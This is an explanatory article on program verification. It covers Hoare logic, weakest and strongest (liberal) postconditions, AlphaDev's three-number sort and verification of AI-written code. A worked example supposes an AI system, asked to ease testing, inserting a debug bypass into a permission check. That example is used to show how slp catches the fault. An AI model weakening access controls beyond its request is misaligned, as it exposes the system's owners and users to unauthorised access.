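# Strongest liberal postconditions and the verification of AI-written code

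## Hoare triples, preconditions and postconditions

Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. A proof covers every input the program could receive, not just the ones somebody tested. The basic tools are preconditions, which describe the situation before a program runs, and postconditions, which describe the situation after it finishes. A *strongest postcondition* is the most exact description of the results a program can produce from a given starting point. Computer scientists worked out most of the rules for calculating such descriptions between 1967 and 1990.

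AI systems that write software have given the subject a new use. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions), which Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile large databases such as PostgreSQL, and nobody was formally verifying it. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a code verification firm with a commercial interest in the results. AI tools accounted for 42% of the code these developers committed, but 96% of them did not fully trust such code to work correctly, and only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

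Suppose an AI system writes a routine that nobody has read, and the person who has to install it wants assurance that it works for every input. Testing it will not provide that. Tony Hoare observed in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that a programmer who tests a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases comes to believe that it will always work, which is more than the tests show. He proposed deducing the program's behaviour from its text instead.

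### States, conditions and triples

A *state* is the values of all program variables at one moment. If a program has two integer variables, x and y, then "x = 3 and y = 8" is one state. Running the program takes it from a starting state to a final state, unless it runs forever.

A *condition* is a statement that is either true or false in each state, such as x > 0. We can treat a condition as the set of states in which it is true, so "P implies Q" means that the set P lies inside the set Q. Kunčak's *Hoare Logic. Weakest Preconditions, Strongest Postconditions* gives the rule that a stronger condition is a smaller set. For example, x = 7 is stronger than x > 0 because fewer states satisfy it. The weakest condition is "true", the set of all states, and the strongest is "false", the empty set.

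A *Hoare triple*, {P} C {Q}, is the claim that if P holds before program C runs and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, gives {x = 1} `x := x + 1` {x = 2} as a true triple and {x = 1} `y := x` {y = 2} as a false one. (The sign := means "becomes".)

Because of the words "and C finishes", a triple can be true even if the program never stops. Gordon's notes include a small loop, `while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 2`, which subtracts 2 from x until x is 0. It stops if x starts at 6, but if x starts at 3 it goes to 1, then −1, then −3, and never stops. The triples {x = 3} loop {x = 0} and {x = 3} loop {x = 99} are both true, since no run from x = 3 finishes with a wrong answer.

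Triples of this kind express *partial correctness*, which means that every run that finishes gives a right result, though some runs may never finish. *Total correctness* also requires every run to finish. Both triples about the loop fail this requirement. Gordon's equation is "Total correctness = Termination + Partial correctness", and people usually prove the two parts separately.

### wp, wlp and sp

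Stating a triple requires both a precondition P and a postcondition Q, but often only one is available and the other has to be calculated. The notation s → s′ means that C, started in state s, can finish in state s′. One s may have several such s′, because the theory allows programs that make arbitrary choices.

- The *weakest liberal precondition*, wlp(C, Q), is the largest set of starting states from which C either ends in Q or never finishes. As a set, it contains s exactly when every s′ with s → s′ is in Q.
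- The *weakest precondition*, wp(C, Q), is the largest set of starting states from which C is sure to finish in Q. It contains s exactly when s is in wlp(C, Q) and no run from s goes on for ever.
- The *strongest postcondition*, sp(C, P), is the set of all states in which C can finish when started in P. It contains s′ exactly when s → s′ for at least one s in P.

For the subtract-2 loop, wp(loop, x = 0) is the set of non-negative even numbers, but wlp(loop, x = 0) is the set of all integers, because every run that finishes ends with x = 0. sp(loop, x = 3) is the empty set.

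In *Predicate Calculus and Program Semantics*, Dijkstra and Scholten (1990) define wp(C, Q) as the intersection of wlp(C, Q) and wp(C, true), the set of states from which C is certain to finish. They regard wlp as more fundamental because it cannot be defined in terms of wp. For example, suppose C is nondeterministic and, from some state, may either finish with x = 1 or run forever. That state is outside wp(C, Q) for every Q, so the final value of x cannot be determined from wp alone. It can be determined from wlp, because the state is in wlp(C, x = 1) but not in wlp(C, x = 2).

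The terminology varies. Kunčak, like many teachers, writes "wp" for the set called wlp here. Some authors use "strongest liberal postcondition" for sp, while others use it for the final states that C can reach only from P, together with those it cannot reach at all.

### Where the calculations came from

Alan Turing had part of the idea in 1949. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) describes a talk in which he proposed that programmers write down definite assertions about a routine. Somebody could then check the assertions one by one, and the correctness of the whole routine would follow. To show that the machine eventually stops, he also wanted a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when it does.

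Robert Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a formal method for flowcharts. He attached a proposition to each arrow of the chart and required a proof of a *verification condition* for each box. This is a formula whose truth guarantees that if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out will be true too. Floyd worked forwards, using a command and the proposition before it to calculate the "strongest verifiable consequent", his name for sp. He also saw that much of this could be automated. The programmer would tag the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the remaining propositions and attempt the proof.

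Hoare applied Floyd's method to ordinary program text and said that his treatment was essentially Floyd's, but he changed the assignment rule to work backwards. Apt and Olderog trace the backward rule itself to a 1969 PhD thesis by J. King. De Bakker later proved, in *Correctness proofs for assignment statements*, that Hoare's rule gives the weakest precondition of an assignment and Floyd's gives the strongest postcondition.

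Edsger Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, extended the backward calculation to every kind of statement and introduced the weakest precondition (wp). It guarantees that the program terminates with a right result, whereas Hoare's preconditions ruled out a wrong result but allowed the program to run for ever. The last chapter of Dijkstra's 1990 book with Scholten covers strongest postconditions (sp) and derives the sp of each statement from its weakest liberal precondition (wlp).

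### The rules for programs without loops

For a loop-free program, which consists only of assignments, sequences and branches, the calculation is mechanical in both directions. In the table, Q[x := E] means the condition Q with every x replaced by the expression E.

| Program | Backwards from Q: wlp | Forwards from P: sp |
|---|---|---|
| `x := E` | Q[x := E] | for some v: x = E[x := v] and P[x := v] |
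| `C1; C2` | wlp(C1, wlp(C2, Q)) | sp(C2, sp(C1, P)) |
| `if B then C1 else C2` | (B and wlp(C1, Q)) or (not B and wlp(C2, Q)) | sp(C1, P and B) or sp(C2, P and not B) |

If evaluating an expression cannot crash or hang, a loop-free program always finishes, so wp and wlp are the same and the middle column gives both. Loops also require a loop invariant, which somebody has to find.

For the assignment `x := x + 1` and the postcondition x = 6, the rule finds the precondition by replacing x with x + 1 in the postcondition. This gives x + 1 = 6, or x = 5. The replacement works because whatever must be true of x after the assignment must be true of x + 1 before it.

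We can also reason forwards through the assignment x := x + 1, starting from the precondition x = 5. Using the same substitution in this direction gives x + 1 = 5, or x = 4, which is wrong. Keeping the precondition and adding the assignment as an equation gives "x = 5 and x = x + 1", which no state satisfies, because x stands for both the old value and the new one. Floyd's rule uses a separate name, v, for the old value. This gives v = 5 and x = v + 1, so x = 6, and v can be dropped.

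The mistaken forward substitution is dangerous because it sometimes produces a right answer. In an example from University of Washington course notes, n = 2ˣ holds before `n := n * 2; x := x + 1` runs. Applying the backward substitution rule while moving forward through the code gives n = 2ˣ⁻¹ after the first assignment and n = 2ˣ after the second. The final condition is correct, but the intermediate one is false. If x = 3 and n = 8 at the start, n is 16 after the doubling, which is 2ˣ⁺¹.

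The rule for `x := x + 1` can be written without v, because the assignment is reversible. The old value is x − 1, and substituting x − 1 for x in the precondition gives x − 1 = 5 directly. Dijkstra and Scholten give this shorter rule for all assignments that have an inverse, but many have none. For example, `x := |x|` sends both −3 and 3 to 3. If x starts anywhere from −3 to 1, the possible final states are those where x = |v| for some v from −3 to 1, which are the states with x from 0 to 3. The old value can't generally be recovered from the new one, so the rule has to keep "for some v".

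These calculations use the unlimited integers of mathematics, which computers do not have. Hoare notes that when a number grows too large for the machine, the program may stop, the result may stay at the maximum, or it may wrap round to 0. If it wraps round, even {x > 0} `x := x + 1` {x > 1} is false. A proof therefore applies to a real program only if the machine's arithmetic obeys the rules used in the proof.

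### One claim in three forms

The forward and backward calculations settle the same question. For any P, C and Q, these are equivalent:

1. {P} C {Q} holds.
2. P implies wlp(C, Q).
3. sp(C, P) implies Q.

Kunčak proves the three forms equivalent by writing out their definitions. The triple means that for all s and s′, if s is in P and s → s′, then s′ is in Q. Form 2 requires that, for each starting state s in P, every s′ it leads to is in Q. Form 3 requires that each final state s′ is in Q if any s in P leads to it. All three hold exactly when no run of C starts in P and finishes outside Q.

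We can show that the triple {x = 5} `x := x + 2` {x > 0} is true in either direction. Going forwards from x = 5, we get the strongest postcondition x = 7, which implies x > 0. Going backwards from x > 0, we get the weakest liberal precondition x + 2 > 0, or x > −2, which x = 5 implies.

The equivalence concerns partial correctness. For total correctness, the test is whether P implies wp(C, Q), and it has no equivalent forward test. Dijkstra and Scholten considered a "strongest total postcondition", stp, for which "stp(C, P) implies Q" would hold exactly when "P implies wp(C, Q)" does. If Q is "true", then "stp(C, P) implies Q" always holds, because every condition implies "true". Every P would therefore have to imply wp(C, true), which would mean that C finishes from every starting state. So no stp exists for a program that can run forever.

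### Choosing a direction

Dijkstra wanted to derive programs from their specifications (precise statements of what a program must do), so working backwards was the natural choice. In one of his examples, the program must set m to the larger of x and y. The goal Q is that m equals x or y and is at least as large as both. He tries `m := x` and calculates its weakest precondition by substituting x for m in Q. The result simplifies to x ≥ y, which is the exact condition under which `m := x` achieves the goal. The same calculation for `m := y` gives y ≥ x, so he has derived both branches of the program and their tests from the goal.

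Dijkstra and Scholten base their theory on preconditions because the forward rule for assignment is complicated and sp deals only with partial correctness. They did not think it sensible to simplify the forward rule by allowing only reversible assignments, since much of a program's usefulness comes from discarding information.

Unlike Dijkstra, someone who receives finished code already has the program but may not have a goal. Reasoning forwards requires only the code and a precondition, which can be "true" if nothing is known about the input. For `if x ≥ y then m := x else m := y`, starting from "true", the strongest postcondition is "x ≥ y and m = x, or x < y and m = y". This describes what the code does before anyone has supplied a Q. To decide whether the code does what anybody wanted, somebody must still state a Q or read the postcondition and judge it.

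Forward and backward calculation complement each other, because the first describes what a program does and the second finds the inputs for which that behaviour is right. Suppose the faulty program `x := y; y := x` is meant to exchange x and y. Call their starting values a and b, so that the precondition P is "x = a and y = b". (Gordon calls such names ghost variables; they occur in the conditions but never in the program.) Forwards from P, the first assignment gives "x = b and y = b" and the second changes nothing, so both variables end up holding b and the value a is lost. Backwards from the goal "x = b and y = a", the result is "y = b and y = a", so the code exchanges the values correctly only when a and b are equal.

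The reverse implication is also useful. If Q implies sp(C, P), then C can produce every state in Q from some state satisfying P. Zimmerman and DiVincenzo (2024), in *Gradual Exact Logic*, prove for a small loop-free language that this relation underlies incorrectness logic, a system for finding bugs. When Q describes a fault, proving that Q implies sp(C, P) shows that the fault can occur.

### Checking the formulas

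Both calculations end in an implication between conditions, which must then be checked. A verification tool can do this with an *SMT solver*, a program that tries to decide automatically whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. To check that P implies wlp(C, Q), the tool gives the solver the negation, "P and not wlp(C, Q)". If no values make the negation true, the implication is proved. For the faulty exchange, the solver would find values that do, such as x = a = 1 and y = b = 2, which give a test case on which the code fails. On hard formulas, a solver may stop without an answer.

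A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a written proof. It can handle statements far too difficult for a solver, but somebody has to write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving them correct had taken 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years of work, or about half a day for each line of C. Kleppmann expected AI to reduce this work enough for formal verification to become mainstream.

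## A sorting routine without loops

In 2023 Google DeepMind published short sorting routines that its AI system AlphaDev had discovered. One of them sorts three numbers with 17 machine instructions. It contains no loop, so the rules for loop-free programs are enough to prove it correct, and the proof is short.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) frames the task as a game for AlphaDev. On each turn, AlphaDev added one instruction to a program. Its reward depended on whether the program sorted the test inputs and on how short or fast it was. Over many games, AlphaDev learned which instructions led to higher rewards. The best human-written routine for three numbers had 18 instructions. For four numbers, AlphaDev matched the human record of 28, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46.

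Large sorting programs split an array into small pieces and call routines like these on them. The team translated its routines into C++, and the open-source compiler project LLVM accepted them into its standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues measured speed gains of up to 70% on sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% on sequences of more than 250,000. The missing instruction probably contributed little. In *On Nature paper about sorting algorithms*, the programmer zeux (2023) timed the relevant code with and without it on one AMD processor and got the same number of cycles. The new routines also avoid jumps, which slow a processor down when it mispredicts where the program will go next. They use conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the last comparison had a particular result. In the calculus, a conditional move is an ordinary branch with an empty `else`, such as `if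 x > y then z := x`.

### The change

The human-written routine compares the second number with the third and swaps them if they are out of order, then does the same with the first and third, and then with the first and second. Each of the three comparisons takes four instructions: one to save a value that the swap would overwrite, one to compare, and two conditional moves. Three loads from memory and three stores bring the total to 18.

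AlphaDev removed one of the saving instructions. To describe the effect, Mankowitz and colleagues call the three values A, B and C as they stand after the first comparison, and give the outputs of the remaining code:

| Output | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| middle | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| largest | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) wrote that the step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut", but on its own the new fragment is a mistake. If A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, the old code outputs 1, 3, 2 and the new code outputs 2, 3, 2. Neither output is sorted, but the old code keeps all three numbers, while the new code loses the 1 and repeats the 2.

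These values can't occur in the full routine, because its first comparison has already put B and C in order. The strongest postcondition of that comparison records this fact and carries it forward to where the instruction is missing.

### Working the change forwards

Let P, Q and R be the registers (storage slots inside the processor) that hold the three numbers, and let a, b and c be the numbers they hold at the start. The first comparison is `if Q > R then exchange Q and R`. The branch rule gives its strongest postcondition as

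P = a, and either (b > c and Q = c and R = b) or (b ≤ c and Q = b and R = c).

Q ≤ R holds in both cases. Let A, B and C be the current values of P, Q and R. Then B ≤ C, and this stays true to the end because no instruction can change the values A, B and C.

The rest of the old code uses a spare register, S. Each row below gives the strongest postcondition after one step, with B ≤ C holding throughout.

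| Step | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | B | C | unused |
| copy R to S | A | B | C | C |
| compare P with R, put the larger in R and the smaller in S | A | B | max(A, C) | min(A, C) |
| copy S to P | min(A, C) | B | max(A, C) | min(A, C) |
| if S ≥ Q, copy Q to P and then S to Q | min(A, B, C) | max(min(A, C), B) | max(A, C) | min(A, C) |

AlphaDev's version leaves out "copy S to P". P therefore still holds A when the last step begins, and the branch rule gives a different result for P:

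B ≤ C, and either (min(A, C) ≥ B and P = B) or (min(A, C) < B and P = A).

In the first case, A is at least B, so P holds min(A, B). In the second, A or C is less than B. Since B ≤ C, it must be A, so P again holds min(A, B). B ≤ C also means that min(A, B) equals min(A, B, C), so the old and new code give the same output.

That proves the new code equivalent to the old code but not that either of them sorts. For that we need a specification. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, use one with two parts: the output must be in ascending order, and every value must occur in it as often as in the input. The second part is necessary because a routine that always outputs 0, 0, 0 satisfies the first. With B ≤ C there are three cases to check:

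- If A ≤ B, the new code outputs A, B, C.
- If B < A ≤ C, it outputs B, A, C.
- If A > C, it outputs B, C, A.

All three outputs are in order and contain each value once, so the routine meets the specification for all inputs.

We can also work backwards to find what the shortened code requires. For P to end as min(A, B, C), the weakest precondition is "A ≤ C or B ≤ C". The code goes wrong exactly when C is smaller than both A and B, as in the example with 2, 3 and 1. The condition B ≤ C rules this out, but it is stronger than necessary.

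Ordinary compiler optimisations would not have found the saving. Ullrich and Hack point out that removing the copy requires reasoning about what minimum and maximum mean, which the standard technique for removing copies does not do. AlphaDev found a similar saving in the routine for eight numbers. At one point in that routine, D ≥ min(A, C), so the code can calculate min(A, C) instead of min(A, C, D).

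The shortened code is safe only where its precondition holds, so anyone who reuses it has to know that precondition. In LLVM's standard library, the corresponding function orders three items on the assumption that the second and third are already in order, and a comment above the function documents this. Compilers ignore comments, so a programmer who called the function elsewhere without first ordering those two items could lose data and get no warning.

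### Equal numbers

The last step of the calculation used the test S ≥ Q. A commenter on Computer Science Stack Exchange (2023) noticed that the code in the paper's figure tests S > Q instead, and that this version turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2.

The forward calculation exposes the fault. With the strict test, the second case becomes "min(A, C) ≤ B and P = A". If A = 2 and B = C = 1, then min(A, C) = 1, so this case applies and P keeps the value 2. In the old code, the choice between > and ≥ makes no difference, because when S equals Q, P already holds the same value.

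The same commenter wrote that the LLVM version apparently does not have the fault. The 17-instruction program in the paper's supplement does not have it either. That program compares A directly with B in its last step and sorts 2, 1, 1 correctly.

The faulty version passes every test that uses three different numbers, because B is then strictly less than C after the first comparison, and S can never equal Q. Ullrich and Hack argued that a routine which only compares and copies values is correct for all inputs if it sorts every ordering of n distinct numbers. They used this as their test when they enumerated all 5,602 of the shortest three-number routines. But the faulty version uses only instructions they allowed, is as short as their shortest routines, and sorts all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 5,602 therefore fail when numbers repeat.

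### How AlphaDev's authors tested it

Mankowitz and colleagues did include equal numbers in their tests. According to their supplement, they ran each candidate on every *weak ordering* of its inputs, or every possible ranking with ties allowed. Three numbers have 13 weak orderings: six with all numbers different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal.

For a routine of this kind, 13 tests amount to a proof. Three 32-bit numbers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, but the routine only compares and copies them, so its behavior depends only on how they rank. If it sorts 2, 1, 1 correctly, it also sorts 900, −5, −5 correctly, so one test is enough for each of the 13 possible rankings, counting ties.

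The number of rankings grows quickly, from 541 for five numbers to 4,683 for six and 545,835 for eight. For longer routines, Mankowitz and colleagues wanted to use the theorem that a classic sorting network which sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every sequence. Eight numbers would then need only 256 tests. But they found that the theorem fails for machine code with conditional moves. Their counterexample is a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that the theorem holds if a program uses conditional moves only in certain restricted ways, and kept AlphaDev within those restrictions for the longer routines.

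AlphaDev also produced a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores a number in one to five bytes. Seven bits of each byte hold part of the number, and the eighth shows whether another byte follows. The new decoder was about three times as fast as the human-written one. During training, the team checked its correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. These tests are good evidence about common inputs but prove nothing about the others. There are about 1.1 trillion five-byte strings, and the argument from rankings does not apply because a decoder does arithmetic on its input. A calculation like the one above would have been more useful here than for the sorting routine, whose correctness the tests had already established.

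### What came after AlphaDev

Other people soon improved on AlphaDev's results. Mankowitz and colleagues had searched roughly 10³² programs by brute force and concluded that no three-number routine had fewer than 17 instructions. Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* gave two counterexamples. A minimum found by search holds only for the instructions and rules the search allowed. Ullrich and Hack's search found a three-number routine in 97 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, while AlphaDev took six minutes on specialised hardware. In March 2024, Ashouri's *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`* proposed a rewrite of the LLVM functions that would shorten the compiled three-number sort by another instruction.

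Machine-discovered code has since become much larger. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite existing programs, achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix-multiplication routine used to train the Gemini models. By 2026 AI agents were writing whole compilers, including one at Anthropic. Checking 13 inputs is not enough to verify programs like these.

One of Ullrich and Hack's experiments shows the risk of searching for code against an incomplete set of tests. They asked a constraint solver for a routine to sort four numbers that had to be correct on only some of the possible orderings. The solver found one in 23 minutes, but every routine it had produced by the time limit was wrong on other inputs.

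Verification of sorting code has also advanced. The documentation of the sorting library djbsort (2026) describes tools that analyse the compiled program for one array length at a time. They reduce its instructions to minimum and maximum operations, then verify that the program sorts every possible array of that length. This is practical for arrays of 1,024 numbers, of which there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ if the numbers are 64-bit.

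### How branches multiply

The calculation for three numbers was short because "min" and "max" hid the branches. Each of the three comparisons can go two ways, so the routine has eight paths. Kunčak, in *More on Postconditions and Preconditions. Loops and Recursion*, traces the formula's growth to the branch rule, which uses P twice, once for each side of the branch. The next branch uses the resulting formula twice, so the number of cases doubles with each branch. The backward rule copies Q in the same way. After 20 branches in a row, the formula has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases.

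Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and contains 20 statements of the form `if b then x := x + 1 else x := x + 2`, each with its own true-or-false input, b1 to b20. Applying the branch rule directly gives one case for every combination of inputs, over a million in all, although x can end with only 21 values, from 20 to 40.

The remedy is to give each intermediate value its own name. Let x0 be the starting value of x, x1 its value after the first branch, and so on up to x20. The program then becomes a list of 20 conditions, which must all hold:

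- (b1 and x1 = x0 + 1) or (not b1 and x1 = x0 + 2)
- (b2 and x2 = x1 + 1) or (not b2 and x2 = x1 + 2)
- and so on, up to x20.

This list has 40 short cases instead of a million long ones. Programmers call this form *single assignment* because each name receives a value only once. If a branch doesn't change x, its condition includes an equation such as x1 = x0. The old values that Floyd's assignment rule introduces with "for some v" now have permanent names, so "for some" is also unnecessary. To verify the program, a solver looks for values that satisfy the whole list but violate the goal.

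In *Avoiding exponential explosion* (2001), Flanagan and Saxe turned this idea into a technique for a tool that checks Java programs. Their formulas grow at worst with the square of the program's size, and in practice almost in proportion to it. The tool could then check large methods that had previously taken too much time and memory.

Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, explains why the method works. The obvious shortcut is to keep the program as it is and give the repeated condition Q a short name, q. This makes the formula small, but a prover still has to prove q separately for each branch. Single assignment goes further because it replaces every assignment with an equation. The statements that remain change nothing; they only rule out runs in which an equation is false. For a statement C of this kind,

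wlp(C, Q) = wlp(C, false) or Q.

Here wlp(C, false) is the set of states from which C cannot finish. From any other state, C finishes without changing anything, so Q is true afterwards exactly when it was true before. The right-hand side contains Q only once, however many branches C has. Leino proves that the equation holds for exactly the statements that leave the state unchanged, which is why the assignments must be removed first. If a program can leave a block early by raising an exception, the formula may still grow exponentially.

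### Small formulas can still be hard

Leino warned that even a small formula can push a prover over "an exponential cliff", depending on its structure. Suppose the goal for the program with 20 branches is x ≤ 40. A solver that tries every combination of b1 to b20 has 1,048,576 to try, while one that works out x1 ≤ 2, then x2 ≤ 4, and so on, finishes in 20 steps. Solvers have many techniques for finding the shorter route, but no known technique finds one quickly for every formula. A loop-free program can encode any logic puzzle with true-or-false variables, and some of those puzzles are too hard for every known method.

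Another option is to check each path separately instead of building one large formula. Students in a University of Washington course use an engine that works forwards along each path, calculates its strongest postcondition and sends it to the SMT solver Z3. Each query is then easy to solve, but 20 branches in a row can still produce a million queries.

Finding a routine is harder for a solver than checking one. Ullrich and Hack asked SMT solvers to find a routine that sorts three numbers. The fastest successful attempt took 25 minutes, and no solver found a four-number routine within a week. With AI-written code, the AI system has already done the search, so the solver only has to check the result.

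### Which arithmetic a solver can decide

Whether a solver can always reach an answer, given enough time, depends on the arithmetic in the formula. The sorting routine needs only comparisons, which are among the easiest cases.

Questions about fixed-width numbers, such as 64-bit integers, are always decidable for a loop-free program with a fixed set of variables. Such a program has finitely many possible inputs, so a solver could in principle try them all. In practice, the solver translates the arithmetic into true-or-false variables, one for each bit. This method would suit the VarInt decoder, and it accounts for results that wrap round.

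Formulas over the unlimited integers of mathematics are also decidable if they are *linear*, meaning that they add and compare variables and multiply them only by constants. Mojżesz Presburger proved this in 1929. The formula for the program with 20 branches is linear.

Multiplying variables together removes the guarantee. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in integers. A single branch can put such an equation into a program, which might, for example, fail if x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Nobody knew whether that program could fail until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution whose three numbers have 17 digits each. Solvers settle many formulas with multiplication, but on others they run forever or stop without an answer.

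The choice of arithmetic can also change the answer, as it did for Hoare's `x := x + 1`. With unlimited integers, if x ≤ y and m is half of x + y, rounded down, then m ≥ x. With signed 8-bit numbers, if x and y are both 100, their sum wraps round to −56, so m is −28, which is less than x. A solver can decide whether the claim holds in either arithmetic.

A feed-forward neural network is also a loop-free program. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer calculates weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero, which is the branch `if z < 0 then z := 0`. After training, the weights are constants, so the calculation is linear along each path, and a question such as "can this output exceed 5 when every input is between 0 and 1?" is decidable if we treat the numbers as exact. Single assignment keeps the formula about as large as the network.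 But 20 such branches allow up to 1,048,576 combinations, and modern networks have millions of branches. The networks inside language models are even harder to verify because they also multiply calculated values together and use exponentials.

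## Strongest liberal postconditions: a permission check

AlphaDev removed an instruction from a sorting routine, and the routine still sorted. Suppose an AI system edits a permission check instead. The original code is

`if role = admin then access := 1 else access := 0`

A developer asks the AI system to make testing easier, and it changes the code to

`if role = admin or debug = 1 then access := 1 else access := 0`

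The owner of the code wants to know whether every run that ends with access = 1 still started with role = admin. The strongest postcondition of "role = admin" does not settle this, because the edit changes nothing for administrators and the result is "role = admin and access = 1" for both versions. The owner needs the *strongest liberal postcondition*, or slp, which also takes account of everyone else who could get the same result.

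### Two meanings of the name

Some authors use "strongest liberal postcondition" to mean the ordinary strongest postcondition, sp. Wulandari and Plump (2020) do this in *Verifying Graph Programs with First-Order Logic (Extended Version)*, which covers programs that transform graphs (networks of labelled nodes and edges). They call a condition a liberal postcondition if it holds for every graph that the program can produce from a graph satisfying the precondition. The strongest liberal postcondition implies all the others. They prove that it describes exactly the graphs that the program can produce from those inputs, which makes it sp. "Liberal" here refers to partial correctness, since the condition covers only runs that finish.

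In *Quantitative Strongest Post*, Zhang and Kaminski (2022) gave the name to a different set. Their slp(C, P) contains a final state s′ exactly when every s with s → s′ is in P. If no s leads to s′, there is nothing to check, so slp also contains every state that C cannot reach. They chose the name by analogy with the weakest liberal precondition (wlp), which likewise includes the starting states from which C never finishes.

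Zhang and Kaminski believed that nobody had proposed this before. Verscht and Kaminski (2024) pointed out in *A Taxonomy of Hoare-Like Logics* that Patrick Cousot had described the idea first, and that Zhang and Kaminski had added the rules for calculating it. From here on, slp has this newer meaning.

### The rules

| Program | Forwards from P: slp |
|---|---|
| `x := E` | for every v: x ≠ E[x := v] or P[x := v] |
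| `C1; C2` | slp(C2, slp(C1, P)) |
| `if B then C1 else C2` | slp(C1, P or not B) and slp(C2, P or B) |

In the assignment rule, v stands for a possible old value of x. The rule requires that, for every v, either the assignment could not have turned v into the current value of x, or P was true when x was v. The rule for sp requires at least one v that the assignment could have turned into the current value of x and for which P was true.

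The branch rule joins its two halves with "and" because a final state belongs to slp only if neither branch can reach it from an initial state outside P. C1 never runs from states in which B is false, so the rule uses "P or not B" for C1 to keep those states from excluding a final state. Likewise, it uses "P or B" for C2, which never runs from states in which B is true.

Zhang and Kaminski use `x := 10` as an example. With the precondition x > 0, the rule gives "for every v, x ≠ 10 or v > 0", where v is a possible old value of x. This is true if x is not 10, because the assignment cannot produce such a state. It is false if x is 10, because the old value could have been −1. So slp is "x ≠ 10" while sp is "x = 10", and the two meanings of "strongest liberal postcondition" give opposite answers here.

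After `x := 10`, we cannot tell from the final value whether x was positive before, so slp excludes the state where x is 10. By contrast, `x := x + 1` loses no information because every final state has exactly one starting state. From x > 0, both sp and slp are therefore x > 1.

### Before and after the edit

For the permission check, P is "role = admin". In the original code, B is also "role = admin", so "P or not B" is always true and "P or B" is just "role = admin". The two halves of the branch rule are:

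- slp(`access := 1`, true), which is true
- slp(`access := 0`, role = admin), which is "access ≠ 0 or role = admin"

Together they give slp(C, role = admin) = "access ≠ 0 or role = admin". This condition holds whenever access = 1, because then access ≠ 0. Every run of the original code that grants access therefore started with an administrator.

This example also shows why slp has to include unreachable states. The state in which access is 1 and role is guest satisfies "access = 1", although no run of the original code ends there. That state is not in sp(C, role = admin), so correct code would fail if we tested whether "access = 1" implies sp.

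In the edited code, B is "role = admin or debug = 1". Now "P or not B" simplifies to "role = admin or debug ≠ 1", and "P or B" to "role = admin or debug = 1". The slp is therefore

(access ≠ 1 or role = admin or debug ≠ 1) and (access ≠ 0 or role = admin or debug = 1).

"Access = 1" does not imply this. It satisfies the second bracket, but the first fails if role is guest and debug is 1. An SMT solver would return those values, and because the code changes neither variable, they can also be used as a test by logging in as a guest with debug set to 1. The existing tests would probably miss the fault. The original check did not read debug, so there was no reason to set it in the tests, and if debug is normally 0, they all still pass.

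If the owner wanted the debug exception, the right claim is that every run ending with access = 1 started with "role = admin or debug = 1". With this as P, slp becomes "access ≠ 0 or role = admin or debug = 1", which "access = 1" implies. The calculation shows which starting states lead to access, but the owner has to decide which of those states should.

A different edit could put `role := admin` in front of the original code. Every run would then end with role = admin and access = 1. A check on the final state alone, such as "if access = 1 then role = admin", would pass, even though every user now gets access. The slp concerns the user's role at the start. After `role := admin` it is "role ≠ admin", because the assignment overwrites whatever role the user had. After the rest of the code it is "access ≠ 1 or role ≠ admin". The condition "access = 1" does not imply this, so the edit fails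 the check.

### The same question as a Hoare triple

A final state is in slp(C, P) if every starting state that leads to it is in P. In other words, no starting state outside P leads to it. The states that C can reach from outside P are sp(C, not P), so

slp(C, P) = not sp(C, not P).

For the original permission check, sp(C, role ≠ admin) is "role ≠ admin and access = 0". Its negation, "role = admin or access ≠ 0", matches the result above.

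So "Q implies slp(C, P)" is equivalent to "sp(C, not P) implies not Q", which is the ordinary Hoare triple {not P} C {not Q}. The owner's question becomes {role ≠ admin} C {access ≠ 1}. Both versions of the code always set access to 0 or 1, so this triple is equivalent to {role ≠ admin} C {access = 0}, which means that nobody except an administrator gets access. Hoare's rules from 1969 are enough to check this triple.

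So slp provides a new way to state a question, but it doesn't make the answer easier to prove. It also has all the usual difficulties with loops. Zhang and Kaminski acknowledge that their calculus can't be fully automated, because it can express whether a program terminates and whether it can reach a given state, and no algorithm decides either question for all programs.

They still see a use for it. Their example is a login program that should grant access only to someone who enters the password "oopsla2022". They argue that if we want to know what a user must have to get in, a programmer can more easily follow a proof about that condition than one in which both conditions are negated. This seems right for a short security claim, though a tool could accept the claim in one form and prove it in the other.

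### The backward partner of slp

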